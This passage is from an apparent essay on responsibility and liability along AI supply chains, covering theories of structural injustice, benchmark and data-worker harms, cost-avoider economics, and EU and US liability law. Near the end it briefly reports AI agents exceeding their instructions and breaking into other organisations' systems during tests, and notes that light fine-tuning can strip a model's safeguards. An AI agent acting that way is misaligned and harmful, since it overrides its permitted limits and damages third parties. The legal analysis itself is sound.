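He borrows a case from McKeown's earlier work to show that participation is not necessary for the duty. Parents in northern Thailand and neighbouring countries sell teenage girls to brothels, where the girls must work until the owner decides that they have repaid the price plus interest. Suppose that some people could make this much rarer with little sacrifice, for example by improving the families' economic position. They have never bought sex, owned a brothel or otherwise contributed. Under Young's principle they have no duty to act, which seems wrong. The principle also cannot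 explain why people who never wear fur feel obliged to campaign against fur farms. And if only participants have the duty, little may change, because the customers and brothel owners are the least likely to want reform.

McKeown's solution was to widen the idea of participation. Everyone takes part in the global economy, so everyone shares responsibility for the injustices within it. Gunnemyr finds it odd that buying bread at a supermarket should create a duty to fight slavery in Thai brothels. He also offers two cases that the wider principle still misses. In one, scientists who have lived for years in a self-sufficient community, cut off from the world economy, develop something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories. In the other, researchers discover an injustice on an isolated island and could help to end it, with the islanders' cooperation and at little cost. He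 thinks that both groups should act. (McKeown does not insist that economic participation is the only possible source of the duty, so these cases count against the principle more than against her.)

The argument that participation is not sufficient for responsibility is about people who take part in a structure but cannot change it. The girls in the brothels are the extreme case, but some garment workers would also face harassment or lose their jobs if they spoke out. Young could reply that people may choose when to act, but some will never get a chance. She could add that nobody is blaming them, but she does say that people who fail to act deserve criticism, and criticising an enslaved teenager for failing to reform the sex trade is hardly better than blaming her.

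Gunnemyr makes two changes to deal with such cases. The first entirely excuses people who have no reasonable opportunity to act. The second turns everyone else's duty into a pro tanto obligation, a serious reason to act that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a garment worker might be able to join a union safely but know that she would earn too little to support her family if she did. She has a duty to join, but her duty to her family outweighs it.

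He also finds a tension within Young's theory. Her four guides to action all concern what a person is able to do. This is true even of interest, since victims have knowledge that reformers need. Capacity is therefore the main consideration in deciding what someone should do, yet it plays no part in deciding who has the duty, and he sees no good explanation for this.

In his own account, several facts about an agent can create the duty:

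- It helped to cause the injustice, or is morally responsible for it.
- It benefits from the injustice.
- It can reduce the injustice at reasonable cost.
- It has ties of community with the victims.

Most participants meet at least one of these conditions. That would explain why participation itself seems to matter, although on this account responsibility depends on the conditions.

### Whether justice needs a relationship

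Both kinds of case have counterparts in AI. A university lab might have no dealings with any of the five firms behind the hiring tool, but have a good method for finding out whether such tools penalise career gaps. On Young's model the lab has no duty to use the method on this tool, but on Gunnemyr's it does, provided that the audit would not be too burdensome.

A small charity might use the tool to fill its vacancies because no other supplier will serve it. It cannot inspect the model or negotiate the contract. Young would still count it as responsible, while Gunnemyr might excuse it. But an excuse covers only what the charity cannot do. It could probably read some of the rejected applications, complain to the fine-tuner and compare experiences with other customers. If reading every application would leave it too little time for the people it serves, it still has a duty to read them, but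 the needs of those people outweigh it.

Young has a good reply to the example of the lab, which is that a duty of justice, in her view, needs a relationship between the parties, and it "is not enough to say that the others are human." If capacity were enough, the lab would have the same reason to audit every other hiring tool, and perhaps to stop auditing and work on malaria. That is a general duty to help, and it does not explain why the data workers have a complaint against the developer in particular. Although they can only ask the lab for help, they can demand fair terms from the developer because it relies on their work.

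*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to its development. One of its five arguments rests on human rights. The paper acknowledges that this argument leaves open who has to meet the claim, because the duty to uphold human rights first fell mainly on states and it is not obvious that technologists must carry it out. A claim that does not depend on a relationship can leave this question open, whereas participation at least identifies someone to approach first.

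Marin questions the contrast between capacity and participation in *Structural Responsibility*, arguing that agents have the power to transform an unjust structure because the structure makes them what they are. This is often true in AI supply chains. A developer can raise data workers' pay because it is the contractor's client, and an employer can stop unfair rejections because it makes the hiring decisions. Even the lab may need the employer's permission to see the applications. But the lab's auditing skill comes from outside the structure, and some tests need only public access to a tool, so an outsider can still have useful power of its own.

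Young objected that the general duty offers little guidance on priorities and is too focused on individuals. Gunnemyr disagrees, arguing that someone who wants to reduce suffering could well conclude that collective action against unjust structures is the best way to do it. He is probably right that outsiders can have a duty, though Young is probably right that it differs from a participant's. Helping takes little in Gunnemyr's examples, but the difference would appear when it takes more. A lab could reasonably decline an audit that would use up its whole budget. A developer could less easily cite expense as a reason not to pay data workers fairly, since it has been benefiting from their low pay.

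The dispute makes little difference for the largest AI companies, because they take part in the supply chain, benefit from it and have the power to change it. It matters more for universities, charities and governments outside the chain. The participation view is too lenient on them, and the capacity view needs a way to choose among the injustices an outsider could work on.

### Testing the claim that someone could have acted

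Writers who call an AI harm avoidable need to show that some actor could have prevented or reduced it. McKeown's housing example sets a useful standard because it describes a remedy that someone had tried and its result. Two recent works that apply her categories to AI meet this standard unevenly.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply them to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. High scores bring a developer prestige, customers and trust, so benchmarks influence what researchers work on. Branford and Kraft argue that this exploits the work of less powerful researchers and marginalizes some of them. For instance, those who work on less widely spoken languages get little recognition because most popular tests of language models are in English. The tests can also mislead users. The paper cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which more than half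 had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

Branford and Kraft see features of a pure injustice here, since no single actor created the competition and most researchers mean well. They nevertheless call it avoidable, because the harms are now foreseeable and influential players have "a real capacity" to change the system. They support the claim of foreseeability well, with years of published criticism. Their main evidence of capacity is that well-funded laboratories increasingly create the most popular benchmarks. This shows that the laboratories have influence, but not that one of them could replace the system with a fairer one. Branford and Kraft themselves write that benchmarks persist partly because no better alternative exists yet, and that reform will need collective action.

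The claim is much stronger for particular decisions. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used a new model's score on it to advertise the model. It had agreed with Epoch AI, the organisation that built the benchmark, to keep their partnership secret until the model's release. Either organisation could have insisted on disclosure. OpenAI later published evidence that models had seen parts of a well-known coding benchmark in training, and it stopped using that benchmark, so a leading developer can help to retire a flawed test. Neither example shows that one company could change how the whole field measures progress. If that would take several laboratories acting together, it would be fairer to blame each of them for not trying to persuade the others to act than for the whole injustice.

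Sharma classes mineral extraction for AI as avoidable and the exploitation of data workers as deliberate. Mining for the metals in chips and data centres has polluted water and displaced communities in places such as Chile, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The harm is foreseeable, since researchers, campaigners and even company reports describe it. Sharma argues that technology companies could prevent it, because they have the money for measures such as auditing suppliers, recycling metals and building fewer data centres.

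This list makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that these companies could reduce the harm. Mining companies, refiners and component makers stand between a data centre and a mine, and other industries buy the same metals. The effect of building fewer data centres therefore depends on how much of the demand for those metals comes from AI. Governments also have power, since they grant the mining licences. Sharma recognises this but concentrates on multinational companies to keep the project manageable. A fuller test would compare what companies and governments could each achieve at a particular mine.

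The evidence that companies could treat data workers better is stronger. Sharma points to Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru that pays well above the minimum wage, limits working hours and lets workers share in later sales of the data they create. Microsoft has worked with it. So better terms are possible, at least on Karya's scale, and a large developer could offer them to some of its data workers now. It is less certain that the same arrangement would work for all the data large developers need.

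But a better alternative shows only that the injustice is avoidable. To call it deliberate, Sharma also has to show that powerful companies maintain it on purpose, and infers this largely from their profiting from cheap labour, knowing of alternatives and blaming their subcontractors. They might instead be indifferent, or leave the matter to a purchasing department that looks only at price, so Bufacchi's worry about intention applies here. Evidence that a company lobbied against labour protections, or told a contractor to keep a union out, would establish intent in a particular case. Without such evidence, "avoidable" is the safer label, and on McKeown's theory it is enough to make the companies morally responsible.

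The clothing industry is a better example of proven capacity. After deadly disasters in Bangladeshi garment factories, about 190 companies from 20 countries signed an agreement that provided for safety inspections, repairs and fire training. They could have done this before the disasters. Sharma notes that they signed under pressure from unions, campaigners, lawmakers and the victims, most of whom had far less power than the companies.

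## The case for liability

A defender of liability would say that the clothing companies delayed signing the Bangladesh agreement because their duties depended on conscience and publicity. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, whether or not anyone is campaigning.

Liability also compensates a rejected applicant who wins her case, which Young's duty to reform the structure would not do. Firms can learn the rules in advance, and courts already exist to apply them. Liability places no burden on most people. An office worker who drafts letters with a language model owes nothing for another company's unfair hiring and need not feel guilty about it.

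None of the firms behind the hiring tool broke a rule, which makes the case for liability harder, but some kinds of liability do not require anyone to have broken one.

### Fault, strict liability and shared debts

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually judge what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If an employer could prevent $2,500 of expected harm to applicants by spending $2,000 on checks, the employer is negligent if it skips them. Once it has made the checks, it owes nothing for the harm that remains.

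Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. In the simplest models this produces the same level of care as negligence, because the firm still gains from every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But the firm, not the victim, now bears the remaining harm, so it also has a reason to consider how much of the risky activity to undertake. A careful driver who never pays for accidents has no reason to count their cost when deciding whether to make a trip. Similarly, an employer liable only for negligence has little reason to ask whether it should rank applicants by machine at all.

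Strict liability also gives firms a reason to find harmful patterns early, because not knowing about a pattern is no defence. A test of foreseeability can discourage firms from looking.

It can therefore cover the unfair rejections even if all five firms followed standard practice. It helps the data workers much less, because liability requires an injury that the law recognises, and a low piece rate that a worker agreed to is not normally one. Psychological harm from reading disturbing text is more likely to qualify. Liability offers no good way to settle Young's question of whether the industry norm for wages is itself acceptable.

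When several firms are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of them, and that firm must then recover the others' shares. In the sepsis example by Hopkins and colleagues, the patient could sue either the speech-to-text company or the maker of the sepsis model for the full amount, if both were liable, and leave them to settle how to divide it. However, a rich firm may have to pay an insolvent firm's share, even if the rich firm contributed little to the harm.

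### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

If several firms could have prevented a harm, the law needs a way to decide which should pay. Guido Calabresi proposed one in *The Costs of Accidents*, which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, considers the most important book on the theory of accident law in half a century. Calabresi argued that in some situations the party able to prevent or remedy a harm most cheaply, called the cheapest cost avoider, should pay, according to the Federalist Society's introductory talk *best cost avoider*. That party need not be at fault, since the aim is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

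Suppose the developer's model serves 200 employers, and each employer's use of it causes applicants $5,000 of expected harm a year, or $1 million in total. The developer could halve this total by spending $100,000 a year on the model. Alternatively, each employer could halve the harm from its own hiring for $2,000. Under strict liability, the results are as follows.

| Who is liable | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm prevented |
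|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| The developer | The developer | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| The employers, acting separately | Each employer | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| The employers, who pay for a repair | The developer | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Holding either the developer or the employers liable would prevent the same harm, because each employer would spend $2,000 on prevention to avoid $2,500 in damages. But if the employers act separately, prevention costs $300,000 more in total than if the developer repairs the model. They could avoid this extra cost by paying the developer to make the repair. Any price between $500 and $2,000 each would cover the developer's costs and save the employers money. However, a repair to a shared model benefits every customer, so each employer would prefer the others to pay for it. The developer could solve this problem by raising its price for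 everyone, if customers believed that the repair worked.

The developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost here only because it has so many customers. With fewer than 50 employers, the separate checks would cost less than $100,000 in total, so it would be cheaper for the employers to do them. Liability therefore fits upstream firms when a defect affects many customers, and a deployer when the mistake is specific to its own use, such as an unusually strict cut-off.

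Courts do not have to divide the damages exactly to get this result. If the developer bore half and the employers together bore the other half, the repair would save the developer $250,000 in damages, more than it costs, while an employer's checks would save it only $1,250 and would not be worthwhile. The developer would make the repair as long as it bore more than a fifth of the damages.

All this assumes that somebody knows the costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* shows how the rule can fail when two parties could each prevent an accident but neither can observe the other's costs. Neither can then predict which of them a court would hold liable. Care by one party also makes the other less likely to face a claim, so neither gets the full benefit of its own spending, and both spend too little. An employer that cannot see inside the model is in much the same position,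 as is a developer that does not know how its customers make their final decisions. Naming the responsible party in advance would avoid the problem, but the party named would sometimes be the wrong one.

### Where deterrence weakens

A firm cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has $300,000 in assets and could make a $100,000 repair that would reduce the damages it owes from $1 million to $500,000, treating the expected harm as certain. It loses everything with or without the repair, so liability gives it no reason to make the repair. It would have a reason only if its assets exceeded $600,000, the cost of the repair plus the remaining damages. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if insurers charge more to cover an unrepaired model. Joint and several liability can also protect victims by letting them collect from a richer firm, but some harms could exceed the assets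 of every firm in the chain.

Victims also have to be able to sue. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, let alone whether other people with career gaps fared as badly. In the example, the repair is worthwhile for a liable developer only if applicants recover damages for more than a fifth of the harm. If the employers are liable instead, each will make its own checks only if applicants recover damages for more than four fifths of it. Suing is even harder for data workers employed by a contractor in another country, since they usually have no contract with the developer and may not know its name.

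Contracts can shift the cost of damages away from the party the law holds liable. If the developer is liable but its standard terms require employers to reimburse it for any damages, the cost returns to the employers, who spend $400,000 on separate checks. When customers understand the risk and can compare terms, the developer may do better to keep the liability, make the cheaper repair and charge more for the model. But a small employer that has to accept standard terms may not notice the clause until someone sues, and then the developer has no reason to offer a better one. A ban on such clauses would help the employer, but it would also prevent sensible transfers, for example to a customer that plans an unusually risky use.

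### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Firms in a chain also adjust their efforts to what they expect others to do. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a developer and a specialist, who adapts the developer's general model for one field. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in the model's performance, the specialist decides whether to improve it further, and each pays for its own work. In one illustration, they agree on an 80–20 split, the developer brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue equals performance, the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5.

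The specialist keeps some bargaining power even when the two firms' costs differ greatly, because it can refuse to take part. When there are many specialists, some contribute their own work, some sell the model without improving it, and others stay out of the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature and revenue rises in proportion to it. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Each firm knows the other's costs and maximises its own profit. A firm withdraws if it cannot meet its minimum profitably.

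The arithmetic is easy to follow if the two firms split the revenue equally and the constants in the model equal one. Let *a* be the level of safety after the developer's work and *b* the final level. Then:

- The developer's profit is *b*/2 − *a*².
- The specialist's profit is *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)².

Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.50. Each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

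Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The developer can then stop working on safety. The specialist has to do all the safety work, which costs about 0.240, but its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer still gains slightly by doing nothing, and final safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect because the developer earns more by doing its share of the work.

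Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect. In their own example, the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue and the specialist only breaks even, while final safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot make a product less safe if the firms still bring it to market.

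Safety rules on both firms can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, final safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Without rules, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. Both would gain from agreeing to do more, but the specialist moves last and would be tempted to break the agreement. The rules make it binding. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 numerical versions of a game with both safety and performance. Safety fell where the required minimum was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

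The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they do not, neither firm in the simple model invests in safety without regulation, so a weak rule has no voluntary investment to reduce. In the hiring example, employers might pay for a tool that does not overlook good candidates, but they have less reason to pay for fairness that only the applicants notice. The model is therefore a better guide to investment in finding good candidates than to investment in fairness.

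The result also applies to minimum standards, not damages. A negligence rule on employers alone would work similarly, since an employer that meets the standard owes nothing more, and a developer might leave the work to its customers. Strict liability has no such threshold, because each further reduction in harm lowers the damages. The result gives lawmakers who want to regulate only the use of AI reason to be wary of lenient standards, but it does not show that every rule on deployers backfires.

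### Spreading liability over many small contributions

Economic models of liability usually involve a few firms whose precautions make a measurable difference. In a structural injustice, thousands of people may each contribute too little to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a puzzle about such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As the New Statesman (2025) retells it, a thousand torturers each have a victim who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends in agony. In Parfit's next version, each torturer turns each victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

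Andrea Sangiovanni adapted the puzzle to structural injustice. *On Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, a master's thesis by Bramer (2023), describes his version. In each of a thousand households, a light switch also sends current to a single torture machine. The householders all know this, but they turn on the lights only because they want light. Rewiring a house is possible but expensive, and nobody can trace any part of the current to a particular home. Sangiovanni thinks the householders are morally responsible for the torture, and that people who knowingly reproduce an unjust structure are responsible in the same way. According to Gentile, Sangiovanni concludes that this responsibility is backward-looking as well as forward-looking.

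McKeown has two objections, and Bramer accepts both. The switches feed the machine directly, whereas a shopper affects a garment worker only through a complex network of retailers, subcontractors and governments. The householders also know what would end the harm, while a shopper who boycotts a factory might leave its workers without jobs. Bramer still accepts that each participant is partly a cause. He borrows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison of voting to a tug-of-war, in which everyone on the winning side helped to pull the rope even if the team could have won without any one of them. But he thinks such a small and indirect contribution does not justify blame.

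The objections work well against blaming shoppers but less well against blaming firms. An employer that rejects applicants harms them directly and knows it could read more of the applications itself. A developer is further from the harm, but distance alone is not an excuse, since manufacturers can be liable for defective goods that reached the buyer through several distributors. A model that a fine-tuner has altered is a harder case. Contributions in an AI supply chain are also very unequal, as if one household owned several hundred of the switches. Sangiovanni's argument therefore works best for large contributors, which ordinary liability can often reach anyway. For small contributors, it differs from Young's model mainly by adding blame, and a court could not use it to decide how much each of them should pay.

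In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) drops the requirement of blame but still ties responsibility to a particular harm. He considers outcomes that are good or bad even though each action behind them was morally neutral. He proposes identifying such an outcome, finding the network of agents that caused it, and treating every agent in that network as fully responsible by default. The agents then change their behaviour, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable. The default resembles strict liability because nobody has to show intention or carelessness. An agent can escape it by showing that it was not involved.

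Two Dutch court decisions illustrate how the default can vary. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court held three cyclists who rode abreast all fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the problem. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored beside three others where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because moving the others would have been much harder. Floridi suggests that responsibility could also vary in proportion to an agent's ability to avoid the bad outcome. His view is close to that of Calabresi, who would also start with whoever could correct the problem most easily.

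The most natural objection is that holding people responsible for something they neither intended nor could prevent is unfair. Floridi admits that it sometimes is, and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks advance notice makes up for much of the unfairness. If all the agents know they will share responsibility, they have a reason to restrain one another, which may prevent the harm. He also recognises that cautious agents might leave the network or give up useful activities, and suggests incentives and something like insurance to encourage them to take reasonable risks.

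Floridi borrows the idea of passing responsibility back through the network from backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. The comparison supports his rule less than it might seem to, because backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, whereas his default makes every agent equally responsible. In an opaque supply chain, each agent's contribution can't be calculated this way.

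Floridi's view is closer to Young's than the comparison with strict liability suggests. Both assign responsibility to everyone who contributes to a bad outcome, and both aim at prevention. Floridi also separates this responsibility from legal liability, so a rejected applicant could not use it to claim damages. But Young holds each participant only partly responsible and leaves them much freedom in how to act on that responsibility, while Floridi starts by holding each fully responsible and expects those who want less responsibility to show why. Placing that burden on a developer or a cloud company is useful, because it knows far more about its own conduct than any applicant does. The same burden would be a bad fit for a data worker whose labels helped train the hiring tool, because she would start out as responsible for the unfair rejections as the developer and would need information about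 the supply chain to show that she could not have prevented them.

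## How European and American law divides liability along the chain

No legislature has adopted a rule as broad as Floridi's. European and American law hold particular firms liable, and which firm depends mainly on the kind of harm. A patient harmed by the sepsis model and an applicant rejected by the hiring tool would rely on different laws, often against companies at different points in the chain.

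The European Union has passed detailed rules for several links in the AI supply chain, although many of these rules do not apply yet. The United States relies mostly on older laws, which judges have to apply to AI case by case.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Regulators can fine companies that break it, but the fines go to public budgets, so the Act does not compensate anyone.

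The EU AI Act's heaviest duties fall on the provider, which is roughly the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. If the system is high-risk, a class that includes tools for filtering job applications, the provider must manage its risks, document it, check before sale that it meets the Act's requirements, and correct faults found later. Deployers have lighter duties, listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the relevant articles as amended in 2026. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Public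 bodies and some private firms, such as certain lenders and insurers, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

In the hiring example, the fine-tuner is the provider, because it turned a general model into a hiring product, and the employer is the deployer. Article 25 can change these roles. Another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

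- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these could surprise employers. An employer that used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, without the fine-tuner, would probably become the provider itself. It would then have to document and test a system whose inner workings it cannot see.

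In these cases, the company that first sold the system stops being its provider but must help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that the company must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing where relevant. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and assistance the suppliers will give, and the amendment extends this rule to suppliers of AI models. A firm that breaks either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

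Making developers share what they know is a sensible response to the accountability horizon. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that a party can properly be held accountable only if it both knows of a risk and can control it. Developers often have the knowledge while their customers have the control, so sharing the knowledge gives customers both. It cannot help with risks that nobody in the chain has noticed.

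The original company can also avoid its duty to help its successor by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which a developer could easily do in its standard terms. The rule on written agreements has no such exception. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. It is therefore unclear what a developer owes when its terms forbid high-risk uses and a fine-tuner builds a hiring tool anyway. The European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these responsibilities in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

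None of these duties applies to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The July amendment postponed both dates because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A tool already on sale by the relevant date remains exempt until its design changes significantly. If the fine-tuner launched its tool in November 2027 and made no significant design changes, it could sell the tool to private employers for years without taking on these duties.

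### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible for the model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are already in force. Their developers have to document each model and give the companies that build on it the information they need. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. It sent several of them requests for information about three weeks later, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, explained in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

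A fine-tuner can take on these duties as well. The Commission considers it the provider of the modified model if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission assumes such a difference if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

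Hardly any ordinary fine-tuner will reach the threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text it is trained on. If the developer trained on 15 trillion words, the fine-tuner would need about 5 trillion to use a third as much computing power. A hundred thousand old job applications of a thousand words each contain only 100 million words, one 50,000th of that amount.

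The threshold spares small firms obligations they could not meet, but it measures the size of a change rather than its danger. A little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, and someone who did this and published the result would probably fall far below the threshold. The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could decide such a case differently.

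### Strict liability for defective software

Compensation comes from a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and it ends a long dispute by including software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU later corrected it.)

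Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer. If a defect in a general model makes a fine-tuner's medical tool dangerous, an injured patient could therefore sue the model's developer, the fine-tuner or both. The firms can agree who ultimately bears the cost, but they cannot use a contract to escape the patient's claim.

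Sellers remain liable for software they still control. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses in Austria, that a faulty update or a missing security update can trigger liability. The sepsis example fits this rule, because the trouble began when a company updated its speech-to-text model. A company that uses software internally does not become a manufacturer, so the hospital would be liable only under other laws, such as those on medical negligence. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers made or supplied it outside any business activity. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify, and the same doubt applies to models that large companies give away.

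The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is hard when two models from different firms interact. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes two ways the directive helps. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. They can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. The patient must first show that the defect or causal link to be presumed is likely, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

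A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence may matter a great deal for AI, because developers often cannot predict how a model will behave. Member states can exclude the defence. Finland does, while Germany keeps it for most products, so people harmed by the same faulty model could receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

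The biggest limit is the kind of harm the directive covers. It includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. On financial loss, *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money. The directive would not cover the rejected applicants' harm either, unless the rejection caused a medically recognised illness, and even then they would have to show that the tool was defective.

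A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments are late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria published a draft later that month, but Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. Until a state passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can.

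### The directive the EU withdrew

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have been more useful to the rejected applicants. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, without introducing strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, although Buddeberg's article on shared responsibility describes it as adopted.

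The applicants can still bring a claim under equality law. If the penalty for career gaps falls mainly on women, it may be indirect sex discrimination. Under EU rules, the burden of proof moves to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination. But the claim is mainly against the employer, who may know little about why the tool ranks people as it does.

In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right wanted less regulation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the July amendment, said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, answered that nobody calls an exploding phone charger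 innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable.

Neither argument quite fits the law. The Product Liability Directive will soon treat an AI model that injures a consumer the same way as the charger. The AI Act does not compensate victims, and its rules for high-risk systems will not apply for at least another year. The main gap is harm that the directive does not list and harm that occurs before a product reaches the market. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and even if the directive covered testing, a hacked company could not claim under it because only individuals can.

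### Lawsuits instead of new rules in the United States

The Trump administration also favours liability, but as a substitute for regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to do so.

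It is uncertain how much existing law can do about harm caused by AI agents. The main US federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the law professor Gabriel Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable.

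Negligence is a more promising basis for a claim because it does not require intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company should not be excused by claiming it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. The argument is persuasive, though most of the cases behind it are Australian or British. It also leaves open what precautions are reasonable and how to divide damages between a developer and a deployer that both influenced the agent. Eastland found few American precedents on either point.

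Two proposals in Congress would settle part of this, and they differ much as negligence and strict liability do. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Lori Trahan's draft in the House of Representatives would make them liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. If an agent got past good safeguards and broke into a hospital's records, the developer would probably owe nothing under the Senate bill but would have to pay under Trahan's. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models. Because the Senate bill focuses on hacking, it would not help applicants or data workers.

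Several states have sued OpenAI. California filed its suit on 16 November 2026, after a series of alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. If California wins, developers could be liable for what their models do before any customer uses them, a stage the European directive does not cover.

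### Three rulings on suppliers

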